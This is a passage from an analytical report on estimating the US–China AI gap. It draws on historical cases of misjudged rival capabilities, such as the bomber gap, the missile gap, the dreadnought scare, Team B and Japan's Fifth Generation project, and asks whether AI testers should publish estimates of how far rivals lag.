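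If several companies adopt clauses like these, each promising to stay only slightly safer than the most careless one, a single careless company can lower safety standards at all of them. A shared rule would avoid this. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI did not specify the exact thresholds, so nobody can tell how much the agreement would slow developers down.

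### Whether to publish estimates of the lead

The models don't support a general rule for or against publishing estimates. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, making capabilities public raises the average risk from 33% to 42%. In the model from Emery-Xu and colleagues, it lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive. Testers can't solve the problem by publishing only when the gap is wide, because rivals would soon learn to treat silence as a sign of a narrow gap.

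Anyone can test a released model, so its capabilities can't really be kept secret. Politicians and executives will make claims about the gap between American and Chinese models whether or not CAISI publishes an estimate, so a careful estimate would mostly replace worse ones. If public claims exaggerate how close China is, correcting them should reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. If they exaggerate the American lead, a correction could increase that pressure, but officials might react even more strongly if they learned the truth later from a surprise release.

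The case for secrecy is stronger for models that companies haven't released, since a rival may not know how good they are. OpenAI has nevertheless decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, in the hope that developers can use it as a common measure of progress. Without an agreement to stop at the same threshold, the figures might spur on a competitor that is slightly behind. But if companies had such an agreement, the figures could help each one check that the others had stopped, a benefit that these race models leave out.

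Testers can also reduce the danger by how they present their results. Officials have less reason to think that a single month will decide the race if testers report a range of four to seven months for one skill rather than an unqualified figure for a whole country. Testers could also report each developer's safeguards next to its capabilities. Participants in the race experiment responded more clearly to a rival's unsafe choices than to the score, and a government that knew only the score might assume that its rival had achieved it unsafely.

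## The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's progress before. Twice in the 1950s, its intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have several times as many long-range weapons as it turned out to have. Politicians and journalists called the first scare the bomber gap and the second the missile gap. The government has since declassified the forecasts, so historians can compare them with the actual numbers.

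### Bombers

The agencies circulated their forecasts within the government as National Intelligence Estimates, joint written judgments that often include dissents. In 1954 they expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. That forecast was close to right, but they raised it because of a 1955 air show in Moscow.

The show included the Bison, a new jet bomber roughly comparable to the American B-52. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts knew that some of any fleet is always out of service, so they assumed there might be 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed. (Other accounts say that observers counted 28.)

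In March 1956 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, which were slower turboprop bombers, by mid-1959. They admitted that their evidence was fragmentary and that they had relied partly on what they thought Soviet leaders would need. Soviet missiles weren't ready, so leaders who wanted to threaten American cities and air bases would need bombers.

According to a popular story, the inflated forecasts resulted from photographs taken by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. In this story, a pilot photographed 30 Bison bombers at an airfield near Leningrad on 9 July. Analysts then multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not realising that the 30 planes were the whole fleet.

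The records don't fit this story well. The agencies had forecast 700 heavy bombers four months before the first U-2 crossed the Soviet border. According to the CIA's official history of the aircraft (1992), the flights on 9 July went over Eastern Europe, Ukraine and Belorussia. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases. Analysts found no Bisons at any of them, although the Air Force had claimed the Soviet Union already had almost 100. The pilot may have seen Bisons at another kind of airfield, perhaps one that received new aircraft from the factory. But the photographs led the CIA to lower its figures that November.

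The CIA history treats this as the end of the controversy, but the forecasts stayed high for more than a year. A CIA memo from May 1957, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, still treated observed bomber deliveries as a minimum. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House by the president's son, compared the 1957 and 1958 estimates. In 1957 the agencies expected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tanker aircraft by 1960, and a year later they expected 100 to 200. By then they knew that the only Bison factory had never built more than three or four a month and had almost stopped production. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

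The American bomber fleet peaked at more than 2,500 aircraft. The bomber gap was probably only one cause of this build-up, though many accounts present it as the cause. Most of the aircraft were B-47s, medium bombers that had entered service in 1953, two years before the air show. The White House also used the U-2 photographs to refuse Air Force requests for extra B-52s.

### Missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American rockets were still failing in tests, so many Americans concluded that their country was behind.

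A month after Sputnik, a committee that President Eisenhower had asked to study fallout shelters warned him that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The Gaither report, named after the committee's first chairman, Rowan Gaither, recommended more missiles and a large increase in military spending. Eisenhower kept the report secret and largely ignored it, but its conclusions leaked. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Democrats who hoped to become president in 1960 had a strong political interest in playing up both Sputnik and the report.

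In December 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to ten ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 500 two or three years later. They had good evidence that the Soviet Union was testing a missile, but hadn't found any operational bases.

Soviet leaders encouraged the high forecasts. Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and in November he said that one factory had made more than 250 in a year. CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact in a June 1959 paper, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the agency.

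The pace of Soviet tests suggested a slower programme. A panel of weapons experts had expected 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August the Soviet Union had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. In their next estimate, approved in February 1960, the agencies accepted that conclusion and lowered their forecast for mid-1962 to between 250 and 350 missiles on launchers. The Air Force dissented and forecast 385.

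Senators were suspicious of the change. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had told them that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because the agencies now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. A week later Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told a Senate hearing that new evidence had also contributed to the change, but he did not convince his questioners. Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat who was about to run for president, chaired the hearing.

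The disagreement then got worse. In August 1960 the agencies produced an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes. Most agreed that the Soviet Union had about ten ICBMs in place, but their forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700.

That same month, the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a secret reconnaissance satellite. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that this one mission provided more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By summer, in a memo that the State Department later published, officials were writing that their estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high".

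On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. They explained in the declassified text, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), that the first Soviet ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for a smaller one. The missile, which Americans called the SS-6, was about twice the size of the American Atlas, and crews couldn't leave it fuelled for long. The Soviet Union had only four SS-6 launchers in service. The United States had 18 Atlas missiles ready in 1960, so the missile gap had been in its favour.

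The table compares several of these forecasts with the true numbers. The main estimate is the joint figure, except for August 1960, when it is the CIA's. The mid-1961 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo.

| Date of forecast | Subject | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | Bisons in service, mid-1959 | 400 | Same | Same | Fewer than 100 ever built |
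| August 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 75–125 | 250 | Same as main | 91 |

### How the estimates went wrong

Analysts couldn't see how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying, so they started from how many it could make. In their February 1960 estimate, they based the low forecast on the output of one factory and the high forecast on the output of two. Even the low forecast gave 140 launchers for mid-1961, which was 35 times the true number. For both forecasts, they assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely once the missile worked. Continued tests seemed to support this, but the Soviet Union was also using the SS-6 to launch spacecraft.

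The agencies had made a similar mistake with bombers. They had good reasons to think the Soviet Union could build 700 bombers and would want to threaten the United States, but it could also do that with missiles.

Gates was therefore right to ask about intentions, although the question didn't guarantee a better answer. The Air Force's intelligence chief justified the highest forecast with his belief that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority. Intentions are also harder to observe than factories and can change faster.

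The second problem was that analysts made assumptions about places they hadn't seen. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the missile test range. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes how Air Force analysts and generals such as Curtis LeMay replied that large numbers of missiles could be in areas that no U-2 had photographed. This was possible, but no one could disprove it until American cameras had covered the whole Soviet Union.

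Finding no launchers in photographs is stronger evidence that none exist when the cameras have covered more of the country. Suppose the Soviet Union had 200 launchers, in 25 groups of eight scattered at random. If American cameras had covered a tenth of the likely territory, the chance of missing every group would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If they had covered half, it would be 0.5²⁵, or about one in 34 million. Real bases aren't scattered at random, and analysts can fail to recognise one, so the true odds would be less extreme. But the calculation shows why the satellites made such a difference. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the likeliest areas and had identified only five confirmed or possible ICBM bases.

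Analysts could also have learned more from the lack of evidence of a Soviet missile buildup. Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's Guided Missiles Branch, estimated from American experience that a Soviet force of 500 ICBMs would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Parkinson and Potter write that analysts could blame poor U-2 coverage for the lack of visible bases, but couldn't explain why there was no sign of such a huge effort. For another year, the agencies kept forecasting that the Soviets would have hundreds of ICBMs.

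The military services' estimates also tended to suit their budgets. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Bird and Bird write that the services' positions reflected their conviction that forecasts of Soviet weapons would affect their share of the defence budget. With so little evidence, officers could choose the more convenient assumption without being dishonest. The CIA had interests too, since its success in correcting the bomber and missile estimates later helped it win a larger role in military intelligence.

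The Army and Navy estimates were the closest to the truth, even though both services had an interest in a low figure. Their 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was still about 12 times too high, but in June 1961 they correctly said that the Soviet Union had only "a few" launchers. The Air Force still put the Soviet force at about 50 in September, after seeing the satellite evidence.

Finally, American analysts took Soviet boasts too seriously. Khrushchev had a reason to exaggerate, since he wanted to look strong and had few missiles. Penkovsky said the boasts were meant to make Western governments plan as if the Soviet Union already had a huge force. Analysts may have found them believable because Sputnik was real and Soviet leaders had announced a genuine missile test in 1957, although a successful test shows only that a missile works, not how many the country has.

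### Why Eisenhower could not publish the evidence

Eisenhower doubted both gaps but couldn't reveal his best evidence, because it came from flights that violated Soviet airspace. The Soviet government already knew about the flights. It protested on 10 July 1956, six days after the first one, and gave details of the routes. "Soviet protests were one thing," Eisenhower told Dulles, but he thought it would be much worse if Americans lost confidence in their own government.

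The secrecy made accurate estimates harder to believe. When the CIA lowered its Bison figures in November 1956, it couldn't tell Congress that it had photographs. Some members suspected that the Air Force had inflated the earlier figures to get more money, or that the White House had ordered the lower ones to cut spending. The CIA also kept the photographs from many of its own analysts, including some who worked on estimates.

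Eisenhower had less evidence about Soviet missiles to publish than many later accounts suggest. The National Park Service, for example, writes that spies and U-2 photographs had proved the weakness of the Soviet missile force, but Bird and Bird say that U-2 photographs never settled how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had deployed. This was partly because Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy to avoid provoking Moscow.

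The need to keep the U-2 secret became a weaker reason for silence after 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Powers was on his way to photograph Plesetsk, then the only operational ICBM base in the Soviet Union. The photographs would have given Eisenhower better evidence, though pictures of one small base couldn't have proved that there were no others.

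### What Kennedy knew

Senator John F. Kennedy was talking about a "missile gap" by August 1958. He drew on leaked, inflated Air Force figures and made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. According to the History News Network, 47% of Americans that year believed the Soviet Union was ahead in making missiles and rockets.

Some historians say Kennedy knew this was false. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, writes that CIA officials told him so during the campaign, and that Eisenhower told him again the day before he took office. On 8 February 1961, reporters asked Kennedy about the gap after his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told them there wasn't one. Kennedy said it would be "premature" to judge, which Reeves calls a lie.

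The record of the campaign briefing is less damning. Dulles briefed Kennedy for about two hours on 23 July 1960 and covered Soviet missiles. Day, citing Dulles's letter to Eisenhower, reports that Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race and that Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. Dulles apparently gave him only the Soviet side of the comparison. Nine days later the agencies issued their estimate that the Soviet Union had about ten ICBMs, with the CIA forecasting 150 by mid-1961. If Dulles used similar figures, he gave Kennedy reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was already far ahead, but also reason to fear that it soon would be.

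By the time of the press conference, Kennedy had much better reasons for doubt, but the official estimate remained high for months. He could honestly have said that the evidence was uncertain. His campaign is harder to defend, because in it he had treated the gap as a fact and blamed Eisenhower for it. In spring 1963 he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of the episode, so he may not have fully understood how the mistake happened.

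### Were the estimators reasonable?

Bird and Bird call the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and there is a good case for this. The Soviet Union was a closed country that had tested an ICBM and launched a satellite before the United States did. It had also deployed missiles in large numbers, though most couldn't reach America. In September 1961 the agencies counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, about as many as they had estimated in June.

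The analysts also gave warnings that politicians tended to leave out. In the March 1956 bomber forecast, they wrote that they couldn't be confident in their figures and that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles, which is roughly what happened. They also corrected their estimates as evidence arrived, and their September 1961 forecast of 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963 was very accurate.

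But the evidence didn't force them to make such high estimates. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the true number of ICBMs, though they did worse on medium-range missiles. The historian who compared the two attributes the difference to the analysts' assumptions. The US Army and Navy also reached lower figures from the evidence that the Air Force used. And the main American forecasts of bombers and ICBMs were too high year after year, whereas honest guesses under uncertainty should sometimes be too low. (Intelligence agencies have underestimated other threats, and in 1976 an outside panel called Team B accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet forces.)

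Another defence is that it is safer to overestimate an enemy. Suppose that being unprepared for a large Soviet force would cost ten times as much as preparing for one that never appears. A government should then prepare if the chance of a large force is more than 10%. This is a good reason to prepare, but not to report an outcome with a 10% chance as the most likely one. If analysts exaggerate the threat to be safe, and officials then add their own margin of safety for the same risk, the government will spend more than the risk justifies.

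Overestimates also led to waste. Bird and Bird write that after Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Some would have been worthwhile anyway, and the Soviet missile force did grow. But in 1967 Lyndon Johnson, by then president, said privately that satellite photographs had shown that American guesses were far too high, and that the country had built things it didn't need.

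### How the evidence about AI differs

American analysts in 1960 had no Soviet missile to examine, but CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, and anyone can download Kimi K3. Testers can therefore check a Chinese developer's claims much faster than the CIA could check Khrushchev's. The September 1961 estimate came more than two and a half years after Khrushchev claimed mass production, while the American and British test results for K3 came about a week after David Sacks's warning.

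The missile gap is a poor reason to dismiss the claim that Chinese models are close to American ones. Kennedy said the Soviet Union was ahead when it was well behind, whereas independent testers have confirmed that some Chinese models are within months of the American frontier. The testers disagree about how many months.

Missiles were easier to measure than AI models in that analysts who could see the launchers could count them, and an Air Force general and a CIA analyst would get roughly the same number. Estimates of K3's lag, however, ranged from about one month to six, even though everyone was testing the same model. More access to the model wouldn't end that disagreement, because testers differ partly over which abilities matter.

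The Cold War cases are a better guide to claims about things outsiders can't test. An American agency can test a Chinese model after its release, but not one that a company is still training or is withholding. It can't test a government's plans either. Epoch AI can estimate the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, but it can't tell from that what users will train there.

Analysts could easily mistake this capacity for a plan, as they once did with Soviet factories. Suppose that ten Chinese developers have 100,000 advanced chips each. They could train a model on a million chips only if they or the government chose to combine them. An estimate based on the country's total would therefore be ten times too high for the largest run that any one developer could carry out alone. As far as anyone outside China can tell, Chinese developers have not pooled their chips in this way.

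Someone could reply, as LeMay did about missiles, that China is building superintelligence in secret. Analysts can do what Inlow did and work out what such a project would need, then look for it. It would probably need enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of China's best researchers, who might stop publishing or leave their companies. If analysts found none of these signs, a large project would be less likely, though a small team with an important new method might leave few traces.

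Forecasts deserve more suspicion than measurements of today's models. In August 1960 most of the agencies thought that the Soviet Union had about ten ICBMs, six more than it actually had. Their forecasts for three years later were too high by at least 109, and the Air Force's by 609. People debating AI regulation often go from a measured lag of a few months to a prediction that China will soon overtake the United States. Even if the measurement is sound, the prediction depends on guesses about chips, money and Chinese policy.

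Chinese officials face the same problem in assessing the United States, and theirs may be harder. Many of the best Chinese models are available to download, while the leading American companies keep their model weights secret and hold back some of their strongest systems. Beijing has to guess how good those systems are and may overestimate them.

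## Other rivalries: false alarms, real threats and missed ones

The bomber gap and the missile gap were both false alarms, but other rivals have moved faster than American analysts expected. In the case closest to today's debate, a warning about a Japanese computer project helped persuade Congress to loosen a law.

### Britain's dreadnought scare

In early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, told the cabinet that Germany was secretly building battleships ahead of its published timetable. The ships were dreadnoughts, a new type that had made older battleships obsolete. Britain expected to have 18 by the spring of 1912. It had assumed Germany would have 13 by then and now feared 17 or even 21, but Germany had ten when the date came.

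Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that much of the Admiralty's information was nevertheless correct. Germany had promised the contracts for two ships in autumn 1908, months before its parliament voted the money, and at least one shipyard had started early. British officials inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. They knew the size of the German shipyards and gun factories, but they knew much less about what slowed them down, such as late deliveries of armour plate and the German navy's habit of changing designs. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship.

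Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, explained the mistake to Parliament two years later. Germany had promised the contracts early for financial and labour reasons, and the large first payments that had alarmed the Admiralty were for more expensive ships, not faster work (Hansard, 1911). He had already corrected his forecast on 29 March 1909, 13 days after giving it. Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts that year anyway. The Admiralty had first asked for six, and sceptics in the cabinet, including David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, had wanted four.

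The arms manufacturer H. H. Mulliner is often blamed for the scare, as in Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*. His company made naval guns and needed orders, and in 1906 he warned the Admiralty that the German arms maker Krupp was expanding. But the Admiralty already knew this, and a senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". The Admiralty relied more on its attaché in Berlin and on Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer, than on Mulliner. In February 1909 Dawson walked across the ice outside a shipyard in Danzig and saw that work had begun on a battleship.

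Dawson was also a senior executive at Vickers, which built British warships and stood to gain from a scare as much as Mulliner did. Both men were right about what the Germans were building, and the Admiralty drew the wrong conclusion about speed largely on its own. The industry certainly benefited, and The Economist wrote in 1912 that an annual panic now contributed to the armaments trade's success.

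Several of the eight ships weren't finished until after the spring of 1912, the date the Admiralty had worried about. The forecast that helped to justify them was wrong, but the ships proved useful, and Churchill, who was running the navy when war came in 1914, was by then glad to have them.

### The German bomb and the Soviet bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb also began with good evidence. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had an official uranium programme months before Albert Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt that such weapons were possible. In June 1942 the American physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the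 German programme. He assumed that German scientists would see the same possibilities and make the same choice. They saw the possibilities but judged a bomb too difficult to finish during the war, and Germany gave it low priority just as the United States began its crash programme.

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, its scientists hadn't achieved the self-sustaining chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. By that measure, Germany was at least 29 months behind.

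British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic bomb programme was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he couldn't accept this conclusion while reports of German uranium supplies and early scientific interest remained unexplained. In November 1944 an Allied team found strong evidence that the British were right. Many scientists had joined the Los Alamos laboratory because of the race with Germany, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist there who left after it became clear that there was no race. By then the American government was planning to use the bomb against Japan.

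American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. In October 1946 analysts expected it between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes the later projections as "more precise but less accurate". Analysts repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested the bomb.

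The United States had tested its first bomb in July 1945, so the CIA's most probable date implied an American lead of about eight years, but the actual lead was four.

The analysts thought that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet Union back, but their figures for Soviet reserves came from prewar geological surveys. A source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to make uranium metal, and the quantity implied far more uranium than the surveys indicated. The analysts still trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme must be going badly.

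They also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. But the Soviet Union had spies inside that project and help from German scientists. It also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. Chinese AI developers have a similar advantage whenever an American release shows that a method works.

Monitoring partly made up for the bad forecast. Although analysts didn't expect a test soon, officials such as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a way to detect one. The National Security Archive records that an interim monitoring network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. The network picked up the Soviet test within days. In January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon.

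### The missiles that analysts missed, and Team B

After the claim of a missile gap collapsed in 1961, American forecasts soon became too low. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* gives these figures for Soviet ICBM launchers.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
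| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Satellites let analysts count existing launchers accurately, so their estimates for the next year or two were good, but they misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted. They thought a few hundred protected missiles would be enough to deter an attack and that the Soviet Union would stop there, even though the United States, with the same aim, was building 1,000. In 1964 even the Air Force, which had exaggerated the missile gap more than anyone, forecast at most 900 Soviet missiles for 1970.

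Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, made these errors famous in 1974 with *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, which accused the government of systematically underestimating Soviet deployments. He was right about the period he studied, but it began in 1962, just after the worst overestimates. Someone could have used the same method on forecasts from 1956 to 1961 to show that the government always exaggerated.

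His criticism helped the CIA's critics get a second opinion. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then its director, let outside panels examine the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its members already believed that the CIA was too complacent. They predicted that within ten years the Soviet Union might well expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

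Team B's weapons forecasts were poor. It expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and there were 235. It criticised the CIA for expecting few SS-16 mobile missiles, but the Soviet Union deployed none, according to Garthoff. It was also worried, rather than reassured, by the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines. Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

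Garthoff had worked on the CIA's estimates and isn't a neutral judge of its critics, but the weapons counts don't depend on his opinion. Pipes defended the panel by saying its real subject was strategy. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints the panel's complaint that the CIA treated deterring a war and being able to fight one as alternatives, when Soviet planners wanted both. The panel was right that Soviet commanders planned to win a nuclear war if one came, but that didn't mean their government wanted to start one.

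Garthoff thinks the low forecasts of the 1960s made the Soviet build-up more alarming when it came, and so contributed to the exaggerated fears of the 1970s. In 1980 the United States still had about 9,200 long-range nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers defined the earlier generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips holding many thousands of transistors. The new machines would reason by applying rules of logic to large stores of knowledge, using many processors at once, and people would eventually be able to talk to them in ordinary language. The target was between 100 million and one billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times faster than existing computers. A new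 research institute in Tokyo, directed by Kazuhiro Fuchi, began work in 1982 with researchers lent by Japan's main computer companies.

Americans had good reason to take the plan seriously. An earlier government project had helped Japanese companies make advanced chips, and by 1982 those companies were selling most of the world's newest memory chips. American carmakers and steel companies had also lost customers to Japanese competitors.

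The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They accepted that the United States was ahead in AI, but argued that it was wasting its lead while Japan had a national plan. They thought that whoever led in machines that could process knowledge would lead the world economy, and they wanted a national centre for the technology. Feigenbaum was a leading expert on the subject, but he had also co-founded companies that sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In October 1983, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT attacked the book's claims about the technology in the *New York Review of Books*.

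The same month, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published its plan for Strategic Computing, a programme that would cost $600 million over its first five years. It had three showpieces: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA had military reasons for wanting all three, but competition with Japan made the programme easier to sell to Congress. DARPA eventually spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The programme never produced the general machine intelligence that its planners had hoped for, and the army lost interest in the slow and unreliable vehicle. But the money supported useful work on parallel computers and speech recognition.

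The claim about Japan also changed regulation. American antitrust law punishes companies that conspire to limit competition, and anyone they harm can sue for three times the damage. Executives complained that this discouraged American competitors from sharing the cost of research, while Japan's government brought its companies together to do so. Like today's opponents of AI rules, they argued that a domestic law was slowing the leader but not the follower.

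Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act, which President Reagan signed in October 1984. Both chambers had passed their versions unanimously. The act told courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. If a venture registered with the government, anyone who sued it could recover only the actual damage instead of three times that amount. Companies still couldn't use joint research as a cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets.

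Fear of Japan clearly helped the act pass, but it was not the only reason, and the fear was about Japanese industry in general more than one AI project. The Reagan administration already favoured looser antitrust enforcement. Economists also argued, on grounds that didn't depend on a foreign rival, that companies do too little research when competitors can copy the results and that sharing the cost makes more of it worthwhile.

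The old law may not have been much of an obstacle either. American computer and chip companies had already founded a joint research company, MCC, to meet the Japanese challenge, and the Justice Department said in 1982, almost two years before the act, that it wouldn't object. Other companies might still have feared private lawsuits. Hundreds of ventures registered in the decade after the act, but some would have gone ahead without it, so the number doesn't measure the act's effect.

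Looser antitrust rules could also have slowed research, because companies that do all their research together no longer have to worry that one of them will find something first. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution-control equipment.

The Japanese project ended in 1992 after the government had spent more than $400 million. Its researchers built working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and wrote an operating system and a programming language for them. They also trained many young computer scientists and advanced the study of logic programming. But they didn't produce the hoped-for machines that could converse or translate, and Japanese companies saw little commercial use for the results. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that buyers had no reason to buy specialised ones. The ministry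 offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described the aims of Japan's project accurately, but those aims were poor evidence of what it would achieve. The market for expert systems collapsed too, and the later breakthroughs in AI came mainly from neural networks, which neither the project nor the American response had prioritized. American companies stayed ahead in computing largely through personal computers, microprocessors and software. MCC had little to do with this, so the outcome is weak evidence that the 1984 act saved the American lead.

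The warning about Japanese memory chips was right, though the one about Japanese AI was not. Japanese competition drove most American manufacturers out of the memory chip business in the mid-1980s, including Intel in 1985.

### The cases side by side

| Case and claim | Evidence then | Truth found later | Policy | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts, 1909: Germany could have 17 to 21 by spring 1912 | Early contracts, big factories | 10 ships | Britain ordered 8 dreadnoughts | Early spending and more distrust, though the ships were useful in 1914 |
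| German bomb, 1942: possible in 1943 | Strong science, captured uranium | No chain reaction by May 1945 | Crash programme to build the bomb | 0.4% of American GDP in 1944; nuclear weapons came sooner |
| Soviet bomb, 1948–49: most likely in mid-1953 | Old uranium surveys, the American timetable | Test in August 1949 | Work on the hydrogen bomb went ahead after the test | Little time to plan a response |
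| Bomber gap, 1956: 700 Soviet heavy bombers by 1959 | An air show, factory capacity | About 200 | Pressure for more American bombers | Hard to separate from a build-up already under way |
| Missile gap, 1957: up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1961–62 | Missile tests, Sputnik, Soviet boasts | 4 launchers in 1961 | Faster American missile programmes | Some unnecessary weapons |
| Soviet missiles, 1964: at most 700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | Good counts, wrong guess about Soviet aims | 1,371 | No single policy depended on it | Greater alarm in the 1970s |
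| Team B, 1976: Soviet superiority possible within ten years | Real build-up, Soviet military doctrine | No usable superiority | Support for the build-up of around 1980 | Part of that spending; the share is unknown |
| Fifth Generation, 1983: Japan could take the lead in AI | A national plan, success in chips | Working prototypes, few buyers | Strategic Computing and the 1984 act | Some of about $1 billion; no clear harm from the act |

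### What a handful of famous cases can show

Six of the eight rows are overestimates of the rival and two are underestimates, but this doesn't mean three-quarters of such claims are overestimates. People remember these cases partly because the errors were dramatic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments hear 100 warnings about a rival and 70 are correct. If historians write about 60% of the false warnings but only 10% of the correct ones, readers will know of 18 false warnings and seven correct ones. They will think 72% of warnings are false, when the true figure is 30%.

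Researchers could avoid this problem by checking every forecast in a series. The CIA did something similar when it reviewed its strategic estimates for 1966 to 1975 and, in 1989, its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces. Both reviews appear in a collection of documents published by the CIA.

Garthoff's history covers the estimates year by year, so it is a better sample than a list of famous mistakes. In the 1950s the agencies predicted far too many Soviet long-range bombers, but they predicted only about 700 medium bombers when the actual number was more than twice that. In 1960 they expected 250 launchers for missiles aimed mainly at Europe and Asia, and the Soviet Union eventually had 709. They had assumed that Soviet leaders would care most about attacking the United States, so they overestimated the weapons that could reach it and underestimated the rest. Cutting every forecast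 in half would have made the underestimates worse.

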